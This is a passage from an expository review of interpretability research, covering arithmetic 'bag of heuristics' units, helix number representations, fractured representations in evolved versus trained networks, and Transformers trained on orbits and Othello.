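Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how individual units in several models, including Llama 3 8B, respond to arithmetic problems. They found that many units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 150 and 180 or a number in the problem that falls in a certain range. Each of these units makes the answers that fit its pattern more probable, and together they usually make the right answer the most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor follow a general algorithm.

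Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models of similar size and found that they represent a number $n$ on a generalised helix:

$$n \;\mapsto\; \Big(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big), \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The helix represents a number with nine quantities, one for the number's size and two for each of the four periods. To add 27 and 35 on the circle with period 10, the model combines angles of 252 and 180 degrees. The sum is 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 126 degrees, and their sum of 223.2 degrees represents 62. The models could still add when the researchers replaced activations with values computed from the helix.

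The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A unit that activates only near 72 degrees on the circle with period 10 would look like a heuristic for answers that end in 2. A unit that uses the circle with period 100 would respond to a range of answers. On this view, the model combines the heuristics into an approximate version of the angle method.

Some disagreement remains, however. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know exactly how the models combine two helices into one, and this is the step where a general method would differ from a large collection of special cases. The models represent numbers compactly, using few dimensions and the same parts for every addition, but it's much less clear that their computation on those numbers is equally compact.

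### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can produce a perfect output even when its internal representations are badly organised. They used small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

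The evolved and trained networks produced almost identical outputs, but their internal representations differed. Changing one weight in an evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the trained networks distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because the network computes one thing in several unconnected places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at generalising and continuing to learn.

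Shai and colleagues offer their results as a reason for optimism, since ordinary training led their Transformers to keep the five processes almost perfectly separate. The results probably differ because the networks had to learn different things. Treating the mouth as a separate part doesn't help a network that draws one fixed picture, because the mouth never moves. In the five-process data, every part varied independently, so keeping them separate helped immediately. Ordinary text lies between these extremes, which fits the overlapping planes that Zhang and Marin-Llobet found in language models. Neither of the small experiments shows how fractured a large language model's representations are.

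### Orbits without gravitation

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the law behind its data. They trained a Transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict future positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that described its outputs. The formula was nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

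One can object that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces. Kepler's laws can predict an orbit without them, and so can a network that has learned the shapes of orbits. The theory of belief states doesn't require forces either, since it implies only that the activations should contain whatever the future depends on, such as the planet's position and velocity.

Vafa and colleagues base their argument on how their network learns a new task, predicting the gravitational force. The force follows directly from the masses and distances, so a network that had organised what it learned around Newton's law should need few examples. By this standard, their network had learned methods that worked for orbits and little else. Like Othello-GPT, it was trained on one kind of data, so the result doesn't show what a large language model has learned about gravitation.

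Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. After further training to output the board, a network often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.6 percent accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes, because those probes had up to 3.5 million games to learn from, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns from a small number of new examples. A network can represent the board in its activations, and even use it to choose moves, without relying on it when learning a new task.
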